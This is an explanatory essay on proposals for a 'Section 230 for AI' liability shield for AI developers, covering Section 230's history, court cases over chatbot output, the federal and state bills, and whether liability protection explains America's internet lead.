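# Proposals for a "Section 230 for AI": the case for a liability shield to keep the US lead, and the case against

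## What does Section 230 protect, and does it already cover AI?

"Section 230 for AI" is a loose name for proposals to give companies that build or offer artificial intelligence a liability shield, a legal rule that bars or limits lawsuits against them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and other advocates of light regulation credit the original Section 230 with much of America's lead in internet business. They argue that AI developers need similar protection for the country to lead in AI.

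Section 230 is a short provision of US federal law, 47 U.S.C. § 230, which Congress passed in 1996. Under it, an online service does not count as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user posts a libel about a neighbor, the neighbor can sue the user but usually not Facebook. Lawyers disagree about whether Section 230 already covers a chatbot's answers. That determines whether advocates of a shield are defending existing law or asking Congress for something new.

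### The problem Congress set out to fix

Defamation law has long treated publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper is liable for a libel it prints, even one in a reader's letter, while a bookstore is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in the book. In the early 1990s, courts had to apply this distinction to online services.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a competitor of Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism, sued CompuServe for libel. An outside firm had uploaded the newsletter to one of CompuServe's forums, and CompuServe had no chance to read it first. A federal judge in New York likened CompuServe to a newsstand and ruled in its favor. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state judge ruled against Prodigy after an anonymous user of its "Money Talk" board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, of fraud. Prodigy marketed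 itself as a family service and had content rules, software that screened for offensive words, and "board leaders" who could delete posts. The judge held that this control made Prodigy a publisher, liable for the post as a newspaper would be.

So a service that reviewed nothing was safer than one that tried to moderate its message boards. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, called this a "perverse incentive" in an August 2026 opinion reproduced on FindLaw.

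Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote Section 230. Its 26-word core, subsection (c)(1), forbids courts to treat a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider." An information content provider is anyone responsible, in whole or in part, for creating or developing content. One post can therefore have several, and a service that helped make the unlawful part loses protection. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) to a site that required people looking for housemates to state their sex and sexual orientation, then filtered listings by the answers. The court held that the site had contributed materially to the alleged discrimination, so Section 230 did not protect it from those claims.

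Subsection (c)(2) protects a service from liability when it removes, in good faith, material it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the First Amendment protects that material.

Section 230's protection has exceptions. It does not affect federal criminal law, so prosecutors can charge a website directly, and it does not affect intellectual property or communications privacy law. In 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking, which allows certain federal civil suits and state prosecutions against online services. Outside these exceptions, Section 230 preempts, or overrides, state laws that are inconsistent with it, but states may enforce laws that are consistent with it.

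None of this settled what happens when a service knows about a libel and leaves it up. A bookstore in that position would be liable. The question arose for online services when an anonymous user posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts joking about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. At one stage Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He told AOL, but the posts kept coming, so he sued, arguing that AOL was at least a distributor that had been notified of the libel. In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), the Fourth Circuit ruled against him, holding that distributor liability is a type of publisher liability and that Section 230 bars both. The court worried that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about. Other appeals courts followed, and liability for content a service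 merely knew about largely disappeared from American internet law.

### Getting out of court early

A company can win a lawsuit and still pay for years of lawyers, document searches and depositions. Its first chance to avoid this is the motion to dismiss, when the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and considers only whether the law would then allow the claim. Section 230 has been unusually good at ending cases at this stage because the complaint itself often shows that a user wrote the offending post. Mike Masnick, the founder of the blog Techdirt, argues in its post *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that the law's true benefit is getting bogus cases thrown out this early.

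The ruling that provoked Masnick came on August 10, 2026. Thousands of suits accuse Meta of running Facebook and Instagram in ways that encourage addiction and expose children to harm. The trial judge had barred some of the claims under Section 230 but let others proceed, including claims that Meta failed to warn the public. Meta appealed immediately. A defendant must normally wait for a final judgment to appeal, but a narrow exception covers rights that a trial would itself destroy, such as a true immunity from suit.

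Judge Nguyen, writing for the Ninth Circuit panel, held that Section 230 confers no such right. It is a defense to liability, which a court can enforce on appeal after judgment. She reasoned that Congress uses plain terms when it wants to spare a defendant the trial itself, citing examples such as the PREP Act, an emergency public-health law that makes covered persons "immune from suit and liability." The Ninth Circuit had generally described Section 230 as "immunity from liability" and had sometimes called it "immunity from suit," but never in a case that turned on the difference. Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) reported that the court also refused to postpone a trial, due to start that Wednesday, in which 29 state attorneys general were suing Meta.

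Masnick, writing on Techdirt, calls this "a huge deal" and accuses the panel of rewriting the law's history. The change is narrower than that suggests. Services can still move to dismiss, and the trial judge in this litigation had granted part of what Meta wanted. A trial judge can also certify a disputed question for early appeal, though this one had declined to do so. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016. But a defendant in the Ninth Circuit cannot now immediately appeal the denial of a Section 230 motion as of right, so it may have to wait until after trial to have a mistaken ruling corrected. The delay matters little where the statute's application is obvious, but considerably more where it is unsettled, as it is for AI.

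### A chatbot under the statute

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content in response to a user's request. A company that invokes Section 230(c)(1) against a suit over such content has to show that it provides an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the content, and that another party provided that content.

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers for many users should easily be able to show that it provides an interactive computer service, since the statutory definition covers services and software that give multiple users access to a server. A developer that only releases a model for people to download and run on their own machines has a weaker argument that it provides such a service.

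Whether the claim treats the company as a publisher depends on what the plaintiff pleads. A libel suit over a chatbot's answer treats it as one, but a suit over a failure to warn parents, or over a design that keeps a teenager talking all night, may not. The Ninth Circuit examines each claim separately and bars it if the duty it asserts would require the defendant to monitor other people's content.

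Most of the dispute is about the word "another." In *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, written against a 2023 Senate bill to withdraw the law from generative AI, the R Street Institute gives two examples involving the actor Tony Danza. In the first, a user types "Create a harmful lie about Tony Danza" into ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused, but suppose it had answered that Danza hates puppies. R Street argues that the user was the one who meant to libel him, yet without Section 230 the AI company would be liable too, and since people will always find ways around safeguards, AI companies "could not operate at all." In the second example, the user supplies the falsehood, telling ChatGPT to assume that Danza hates puppies and to make up a reason. ChatGPT offered a rare allergy, with a disclaimer that this was fiction, but a malicious user could cut the disclaimer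 and post the rest.

The Danza example fits the statute less neatly than R Street would like. In the "harmful lie" version, the user supplied the target and the wish to lie, but the model supplied the detail about puppies. That makes the company responsible at least "in part" for the content, which is enough to meet the definition of an information content provider. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has suggested that courts could end up treating the model and user as "some kind of co-creators," and Reason quotes him as saying that this status has no clear precedent. A co-creator would struggle to show that the content came from "another." The company has a stronger defense in the allergy version, because the user supplied the damaging premise.

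The company also probably doesn't need Section 230 here. Libel requires a false statement that somebody could take as fact, and a user who asked for a lie knows it is false. The damage starts when the user posts it, and the user is then the publisher. Jess Miers, a legal scholar who favors coverage, argues in Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately got around its reasonable safeguards. But that argument is about fault, and a court could accept it without relying on Section 230.

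A false statement that nobody asked for is much harder for the company to defend. *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024) describes the suit that the radio host Mark Walters brought against OpenAI in Georgia. A ChatGPT user was researching a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to the complaint, ChatGPT suggested that Walters had embezzled from the foundation. The user had not asked for a false accusation and had no reason to expect one. It is difficult to identify "another information content provider" that supplied it.

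### The search-snippet argument and its critics

R Street responds that the raw material came from third parties. It notes that courts have regularly applied Section 230 to the output of algorithms, including the snippets with which Google summarizes search results, and that ChatGPT's text is "similarly formed from third-party content." Miers has made the same comparison, adding that a chatbot produces nothing until a user prompts it. The argument has decent precedent in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). A Texas man sued because a Google snippet had placed his name next to the words "indecency with a child," which belonged to the case listed just before his own, and the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google. The statute's definitions also support this argument, since they include software that will "digest" and "reorganize" content.

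But every word of the O'Kroley snippet appeared on the page Google was indexing. A language model composes new sentences, some of which assert things that appear nowhere in its sources. Krista Baughman, in Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, argues that the "remix" defense should fail whenever the plaintiff can prove that the false claim did not exist in any form before the chatbot produced it. She also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people, too, speak by rearranging words they have encountered before, and that this does not excuse them from libel.

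In 2026, the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google in a case similar to O'Kroley's, but over generated text instead of a snippet. The text came from AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. Glyn Moody recounts on Techdirt that the summaries had tied two publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies, and that none of the linked pages made those connections. The court held that the overviews were Google's own content. German law has no Section 230, so the ruling carries no weight in an American court, though an American court could apply the same reasoning easily enough.

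Cox and Wyden, who wrote Section 230, also said in 2023 that it does not protect what a generative model creates. Cox's reason was that the law protects a service only if it did not contribute to the content at issue. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, agrees that such content is not protected. What legislators say about a statute 27 years later does not bind a judge, but it makes it harder to claim that the law was always meant to cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the question in February 2023, during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He said that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content, "and that is not protected." Accounts of the remark often omit his next words, "Let's assume that's right," which set up a hypothetical.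 The Supreme Court disposed of the case without interpreting Section 230.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared to distance generative AI companies from broad reliance on Section 230 when a senator asked about it in May 2023, according to *What the social media addiction cases foreshadow for AI tort litigation*, a paper from the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner.

Coverage probably depends on the output. The snippet cases fit when a chatbot quotes a web page or summarizes it faithfully, but not when it invents an embezzlement. Even R Street says only that ChatGPT's outputs "may well be covered."

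### What the courts have done

Companies and plaintiffs have both avoided the question of whether Section 230 covers AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* says that OpenAI could have raised Section 230 against Walters but chose not to, and suggests that it did not want to risk a bad precedent in a case it could win without that defense. OpenAI won in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that no reasonable person could have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's disclaimers, and that OpenAI's work on reducing such errors showed it had not been negligent.

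*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the case people most often cite on AI liability, but it did not decide whether Section 230 covers AI either. Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. Brittain (2025), in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*, reports that the companies argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but did not persuade Judge Anne Conway. She let claims proceed under product liability, the law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective design or manufacture, or from missing warnings. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes that she did not address Section 230 in that ruling, though treating the system as a product could weaken a Section 230 defense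 later. Some accounts, including Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, wrongly report that she rejected Section 230 immunity. The parties settled in 2026, so no appeals court will review her reasoning.

Fortune (2025) reported in October 2025 that no court had yet ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, came close in two decisions issued on the same day in March 2026. Both cases arose from Facebook ads that lured people into buying Chinese penny stocks so that the organizers could sell at a profit. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, compares the two. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Section 230 barred their claims because the scammers alone had written the lies. In *Bouck v.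 Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative tool, Advantage+ Creative, had written some of the false text based on the scammers' message. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case, writing that the tool would not have come up with the wording without the scammers' "inspiration," but "that language is still the creation of Meta."

This is close to the Danza example, since it involves a malicious user, a model that elaborates, and a company that wants to blame the user. The company lost. Goldman reasonably infers that Section 230 may not cover newly generated material but still covers verbatim copying.

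*Bouck* is weak precedent, though. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter stress that the judge was taking the plaintiffs' allegations as true and that his decision does not bind other courts. The plaintiffs got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta had helped write the false ads. In June Seeborg dismissed their case on the ground that this argument made it a securities fraud suit, and a federal statute bars bringing such suits under state law.

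How the Section 230 defense failed may matter more for AI companies. Seeborg found a factual dispute about whether Meta's contribution was material, which a judge cannot resolve on a motion to dismiss. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes a wider reluctance to apply the law at that stage when plaintiffs allege that AI tools helped make the content. A company might still persuade a court that its model only reworked what the user supplied, but only after discovery, and in the Ninth Circuit it would have no automatic right to appeal the denial of its motion before then. That protection is much less valuable than the one websites got used to.

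Lawsuits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, could force courts to decide more clearly whether Section 230 covers AI. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, reports that three Tennessee teenagers sued in March, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. If the allegation is true, a user wanted the unlawful result and the model made it, as in the Danza example, but here the harm is in the image itself, and a disclaimer about fiction would not cure it. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California has refused to pause a separate proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes or send it to Texas.

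## What have Thierer, R Street and others actually proposed?

The idea of copying Section 230 for another technology predates chatbots. It began with a proposal for household robots that was much narrower than the slogan "Section 230 for AI" implies.

### Robots, printers and headsets

Ryan Calo, then at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, suggested limited immunity for robot makers in November 2009. In *Robotics & The Law*, he explained that he wanted immunity only from "certain theories of civil liability," chiefly those that blame a maker because its robot can do many things. He was correcting some readers of his press interviews, who had concluded that he wanted total immunity. His working paper from the same month, *Section 230 Immunity for Personal Robotics* (Calo 2009), also proposed immunity for harm from a valid safety mechanism, much as Section 230 covers good-faith moderation.

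Calo (2011) gave the full argument in *Open Robotics*, starting from ordinary computers. If Word freezes and destroys a term paper, the student can't sue Microsoft, because courts generally limit purely financial losses to what the sales contract allows. That doctrine doesn't cover physical injury, and robots can injure people. The problem is worst for what Calo called open robots, which have no fixed function, run other people's software and let owners alter the hardware. Their makers can't easily blame a customer for misusing or modifying a product sold for any use and any modification. Calo feared that investors would turn back to single-purpose machines, and that the United States would fall behind countries where suing is harder.

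Calo proposed that Congress bar suits against makers of open robots when the injury came from the use the owner chose for the robot, nonproprietary software the owner chose to run, or the owner's physical changes to the machine. If an outside developer's yard-work program made the robot break a neighbor's fence, neither the owner nor the neighbor could sue the manufacturer. They could still sue if the robot was unmodified and running the manufacturer's own software, or if negligent design of the platform was entirely to blame. Calo rejected blanket immunity because it would remove a reason to build safe robots. He also suggested that owners might carry insurance, and that Congress should revisit the shield if the industry flourished.

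Calo doubted that companies writing robot software needed the same immunity, because they usually design for a particular purpose and can better foresee how people will use the product. That reasoning doesn't fit a general-purpose chatbot well, since its developer can't foresee most of its uses. But a chatbot that gives a bad answer straight from its developer's servers looks a lot like an unmodified robot running its maker's own program, and Calo would still have allowed lawsuits against the maker in that case.

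Thierer took up the idea in the Technology Liberation Front's *A Section 230 for the “Makers” Movement* (March 2016). He called Calo's proposal "entirely convincing" and extended it from robotics to 3D printing, virtual reality and augmented reality. He argued that liability should fall on the person who misuses a general-purpose tool, not on its maker.

Thierer described three existing laws that Congress could copy. The first was Section 230 itself. Critics said courts had stretched it well beyond what Congress intended, but he thought that even if they had, the result was a net positive.

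The second was the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which blocks most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. As Thierer noted, companies have to qualify for this protection, for instance by following licensing and record-keeping rules. The act's stated purpose, which Calo quotes, covers only harm from a gun that "functioned as designed and intended," so the act offers little protection to the maker of a gun that explodes in its owner's hand.

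Thierer's third model was the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Lawsuits had driven dozens of companies out of the vaccine business, so Congress set up a program that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. It is the only one of the three laws that compensates victims. Thierer doubted that most of the newer technologies would need such a fund, though he thought one might suit 3D-printed medical devices. He also said nobody could decide how large the fund should be until some harm had occurred.

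Thierer would have preferred a "General-Purpose Technology Immunization Act" covering all such tools, but he thought it would face too much opposition to pass. AI was not one of his three sectors and came up only through driverless cars, for which he thought Congress might need to provide limited immunity, partly because American plaintiffs who lose don't have to pay the other side's lawyers. The essay was a sketch for a law review article and contained no statutory language, but it is probably his most explicit call for new immunities modeled on Section 230.

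### Defending the old law

The next dispute was over S. 1993, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would take protection away. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2023. Its text, the U.S. Senate's *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934*, provides that Section 230 shall not "impair or limit any claim in a civil action," or any criminal charge, against an online service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. For those claims, it would keep only the protection for good-faith moderation.

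"Involves the use" is broad. A site that used a language model to translate or summarize a user's libelous post could have lost its defense even for the user's own words, if a court decided that the translation or summary was part of the conduct at issue. The bill would not have affected a website merely because a user posted a picture made with someone else's AI tool, since the service itself had to use or provide the AI.

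In late 2023, the R Street Institute attacked this bill in its commentary with the Tony Danza examples. It warned that S. 1993 would hobble American developers as Chinese companies and the United Arab Emirates released powerful open models. It also objected to the senators' wider plan for an AI agency that would license high-powered systems. It drafted no new protection for AI and argued only for leaving existing law alone. It overstated the bill's effect when it said S. 1993 would "introduce liability" for OpenAI, since the bill would only have removed a defense.

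Hawley asked the Senate to pass S. 1993 by unanimous consent at the end of 2023. R Street Institute (2023) signed a coalition letter against the bill, dated December 11. According to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023), TechFreedom organized the letter, and the signers included the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The signers objected that the bill threatened free expression and content moderation as well as innovation. Signing the letter did not commit them to supporting a new shield for AI companies. The Senate never passed the bill, which expired with that Congress.

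In press comments in 2024, Thierer came closer to asking for something new. In an article excerpted as the R Street Institute's *Google's AI answers could come back to bite it*, he worried that innovation could suffer if Congress did not extend Section 230 to AI tools. He was most concerned about small firms and open-source developers, who "could be decimated as frivolous legal claims accumulate." In another article, the R Street Institute's *The AI Industry Is Steaming Toward A Legal Iceberg*, he said companies weren't lobbying for such an extension because many lawmakers wanted to gut Section 230, and the companies preferred to keep the law they had. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also argues for preserving a stable liability framework as generative AI develops.

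### From lawsuits to state laws

By 2025 the advocates worried most about state legislatures, where members had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in under five months. That May, Thierer asked a House subcommittee for a "learning period" moratorium on state AI regulation (*Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*). He cited as precedents a 1998 law that stopped states from imposing certain taxes on internet commerce and a 2004 law that restrained regulation of commercial human spaceflight, neither of which had much to do with immunity from lawsuits.

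Opponents said a moratorium would leave consumers unprotected. Thierer replied that consumers could still rely on existing law, including "product defects law" and "common law remedies," the judge-made rules behind most injury suits. His 2016 essay treated lawsuits as the threat to innovation, but in this reply they are part of the reason the country can do without new regulation. The two positions are compatible if the earlier one covers only harm by third parties, but a broad liability shield would weaken the protection he cited.

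House Republicans' 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium under which no state "may enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models," AI systems or automated decision systems (quoted in Hung 2026). It had exceptions, including one for general laws that treat AI like anything else. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the provision didn't replace the state rules with federal ones. That was unusual and perhaps unconstitutional, since the Supreme Court has held that Congress can't forbid states to legislate in a field without itself regulating the private parties involved. The House passed the bill with the moratorium, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025.

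Thierer returned to the House that September with a more detailed plan, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025). He said Congress could try the moratorium again or permanently preempt state rules for the most advanced models and state requirements for bias audits and impact assessments. A federal standards agency would oversee the safety of advanced models, and states would keep the power to punish harmful uses under general laws. On liability, he said only that Congress might consider "tailored liability rules," and he did not describe any.

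The White House then proposed the language closest to Section 230. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, dated March 20, 2026, recommends that Congress preempt unduly burdensome state AI laws. It adds that states should not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes the framework as the direct follow-up to a December 2025 executive order that called for a national AI law.

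Like Section 230, that sentence separates the company from the person who misuses its service. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that it also avoids the question of who created the output. But while "penalize" plainly covers a fine under a state AI law, it is unclear whether it covers damages that a jury awards to a victim. The White House also wants states to keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against developers, including laws against fraud. If a prosecutor used an ordinary fraud statute against a developer whose customer had swindled someone, the two recommendations would conflict, and Congress would have to choose between them. R Street welcomed the document and, in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, said it expected many state policies and general laws to survive.

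A bipartisan House proposal followed on June 4. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents it as a draft for public comment by the California Republican and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years but left general laws and common-law remedies in place, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). It would also have imposed new federal duties on developers, including transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Large developers would undergo audits twice a year, and *A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the draft's liability shield would protect the auditors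 rather than the developers.

The House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft the same day in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft's six backers then introduced a bill on federal oversight of the most advanced AI. The bill went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

R Street did not support every deal that offered preemption. In June 2026, press reports described a possible bargain in which technology companies would support several online safety bills in return for some preemption. In the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills*, Josh Withrow and Thierer urged everyone to reject it. One of the bills would make app stores verify users' ages, and another would make platforms responsible for preventing vaguely defined harms to minors. Withrow and Thierer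 considered these unconstitutional and expected only "Swiss cheese" preemption in exchange.

Since then, Congress has moved further from a pure shield. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a September Reuters report that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to override state AI laws. The bill would also give developers a duty to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, but its text had not been published. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier to sue developers. Critics still apply the Section 230 label to the preemption bills, as in Tech Policy Press' *A new Section 230*.

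### Shields with conditions

The proposals that do protect AI developers from lawsuits come mostly from other people, and they are safe harbors that apply only while the company meets stated conditions.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill covers errors by AI products that "learned professionals," such as doctors and lawyers, use to serve clients. A developer would be immune from civil suits over those errors if it had published a description of the model and the instructions that govern its behavior, and had documented the model's known limits and failures. The developer would have 30 days to update the documents after finding a new failure, and would lose its immunity for reckless or willful misconduct. The bill's premise is that professionals will check the AI's work and answer to their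 clients for mistakes.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, published *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* in April 2025. Under his plan, the government would license private bodies to set standards for advanced AI and inspect developers who chose to join. Certified developers would be protected from tort suits (civil claims for injury or loss) over customers' misuse of their models, but would lose that protection if they behaved recklessly or deceitfully. The plan is close to Thierer's gun-law model but adds inspections.

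Two state bills offered similar bargains. California's SB 813 (2025) would have shielded developers who complied with third-party standards, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes. In an early version, certification was a defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, so the shield covered more than misuse by customers. Illinois's SB 3444 (2026), which OpenAI supported, covered only catastrophes, such as a biological weapon attack that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or property damage of at least $1 billion. A developer would not be liable if it published its safety plans and reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Illinois legislators passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires independent audits.

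### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who gets protection | From which claims | Conditions | Duration | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calo's selective immunity (2011) | Makers of open robots | Injuries from owners' uses, software choices or modifications | Platform design not clearly at fault | Temporary, no fixed term | Academic proposal |
| Thierer's "makers" immunity (2016) | Makers and platforms in robotics, 3D printing and virtual reality | Harm from third parties' uses | Depends on the model chosen | Unspecified | Essay, never drafted as a bill |
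| House moratorium (2025) | Companies subject to state AI laws | Enforcement of AI-specific state laws | None | 10 years | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| White House framework (2026) | AI developers | State penalties for third parties' unlawful conduct | None stated | Unspecified | Recommendation to Congress |
| Great American AI Act draft (2026) | Developers; separately, their auditors | State laws on AI development; for auditors, liability claims | New federal duties for large developers | 3 years for preemption | Discussion draft; backers later introduced the FRONTIER Act |
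| RISE Act (2025) | AI developers | Civil suits over errors in professionals' use of AI | Disclosure and updates; no recklessness | No expiry | Introduced, not enacted |
| Ball's private governance (2025) | Certified developers | Tort suits over customers' misuse | Certification; no recklessness or deceit | While certified | Policy paper |
| California SB 813 (2025, early version) | Certified developers | Personal injury and property damage | Compliance with third-party standards | While certified | Not enacted |
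| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm only | Published safety plans and reports; no intent or recklessness | No fixed term | Not enacted |

Suppose a swindler gets a chatbot to write a letter that appears to come from a bank, and a retiree believes it and loses her savings. She sues the chatbot's developer. Ball's plan would block her suit if the developer was certified. Thierer's 2016 principle would also protect the developer, although his list of sectors did not include chatbots. Calo's would too, if a chatbot counted as an open platform. The White House recommendation is aimed at this situation, but her suit might survive if "penalize" means only government penalties. The moratorium and the June 2026 draft would not have stopped her from suing under ordinary negligence law. The RISE Act would not stop her either, because the swindler was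 not a professional serving a client, and the Illinois bill would not because her loss was too small. She would still have to persuade a court that the developer had been careless, which may be difficult.

Now suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects, and the answer includes a dose ten times too high. He takes that dose and is hospitalized. The proposals that protect developers from liability for third-party misuse would not apply, because nobody misused the chatbot. The moratorium would have stopped his state from enforcing a special law on medical chatbots, but he could still have sued over a defective product. Under the RISE Act, he could sue the developer because he used the chatbot himself. If his doctor had asked the chatbot and passed the dose on, a developer that had made the required disclosures would be immune, and the patient would have to sue the doctor. Only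 the early version of SB 813 would have given a certified developer a defense whether the patient or the doctor used the chatbot.

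## Did Section 230 build America's internet lead?

Advocates of a liability shield for AI rely heavily on history. They argue that American law in the 1990s lowered the legal risk of running an internet company, which drew the investment that produced the world's leading firms, while Europe chose regulation and fell behind.

### Which policy gets the credit?

Thierer builds the argument around the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a policy statement the Clinton White House published in July 1997. It said the private sector should lead and the internet should be "a market driven arena not a regulated industry." Ira Magaziner, a Clinton adviser who had helped write it, defended the approach in a 1999 speech in Aspen. According to R Street's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* (2024), he warned that the internet changed too fast for rules tied to any one technology, and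 that European-style regulation would be bureaucratic and unpredictable. He wanted governments to "agree not to act." He also predicted $300 billion in online economic output by 2002, and R Street treats the trillions that followed as vindication.

That essay never mentions Section 230. Writing for the Technology Liberation Front (2017), Thierer does include it in a longer list of policies, along with the decision to open the internet to commerce and a 1998 law against discriminatory internet taxes. He also credits *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), in which the Supreme Court struck down restrictions on "indecent" material online.

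But when senators tried to deny Section 230 protection to generative AI in 2023, the R Street Institute said the law was probably "responsible for more economic growth than any provision of law" that Congress had enacted in recent decades. This is a much stronger claim. America might have led because its internet was open and lightly regulated, even if courts had treated websites like bookstores. The history of light regulation gives some support to people who want to block state AI laws, but anyone who wants a new liability shield needs evidence about liability itself.

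### What the digital economy figures count

R Street backs its claim with figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the federal agency that calculates GDP. In 2021, the US digital economy had $3.7 trillion in gross output and 8 million jobs. Gross output counts some things twice. For example, a chip is counted when its maker sells it and again as part of the price of a computer. Value added, which avoids this double counting, was $2.41 trillion, or 10.3% of GDP.

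Most of this activity has little to do with hosting other people's speech. The bureau's definition includes computer hardware, software, telecommunications, cloud services and the margins that wholesalers and retailers earn on online sales. A company doesn't need Section 230 to make and sell routers, run a mobile network or sell its own goods online.

*Don't Shoot the Message Board* (Masnick, 2019), which defends strong liability protection, gives a rough idea of how many jobs are at stake. It counts 3,889 American "platform" companies that generally rely on such protection, with about 280,000 employees, or 3.5% of R Street's figure of 8 million jobs. The count is certainly too low, because the companies' combined 2017 revenue of $138 billion is less than the combined revenue of Google's parent and Facebook that year. But even five times as many employees would be less than a fifth of R Street's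 figure.

R Street also points out that 18 of the world's 25 most valuable digital companies are American. Any such list includes Apple and Microsoft, which were founded in the 1970s and grew by selling computers and software.

### The legal comparison

*How Law Made Silicon Valley* (Chander 2014) makes the fullest case that law explains the American lead. It argues that good universities and plentiful capital may explain why Silicon Valley did better than other parts of the United States, but not why American firms beat those of Europe and Asia. Chander, then a law professor at the University of California, Davis, thanks Google for research awards that supported the work.

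He imagines venture capitalists in about 2005, deciding whether to put $100 million into a site where millions of people share text, photos and videos. If a court could make the site pay for its users' wrongs, or order it to check every post, the investors might lose their money. American law removed much of this danger. Section 230 protected MySpace, for example, when a family sued over a man's assault on a girl he had met through the site. By contrast, South Korea's Supreme Court in 2009 held four web portals liable for defamatory posts about one man, and said that portals had to remove such posts even if the victim had not complained. The largest award was only about $5,700, but portals host so many posts that such awards could add up.

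Chander shows that the laws differed, and Facebook told investors in 2012 that it might have less protection abroad. Chander doesn't estimate how much investment moved as a result. He also credits several other features of American law, including its copyright rules and weak privacy protections. Some of his most striking examples come from copyright. Google and Yahoo kept their search servers out of Japan because they feared its copyright law, and Japanese police arrested a researcher for distributing file-sharing software he had written.

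### Putting a number on it

Masnick tried to measure the gap in a report that his Copia Institute published with NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies. He found that American web platforms attracted four to six times as much venture capital as European ones between 2005 and 2007. Around 2000, American venture funds had been raising about twice as much as European funds overall, so he divided by two and credited the remaining two- to threefold difference to stronger liability protection. This assumes that American platforms had no other advantage, such as a large home market with one main language.

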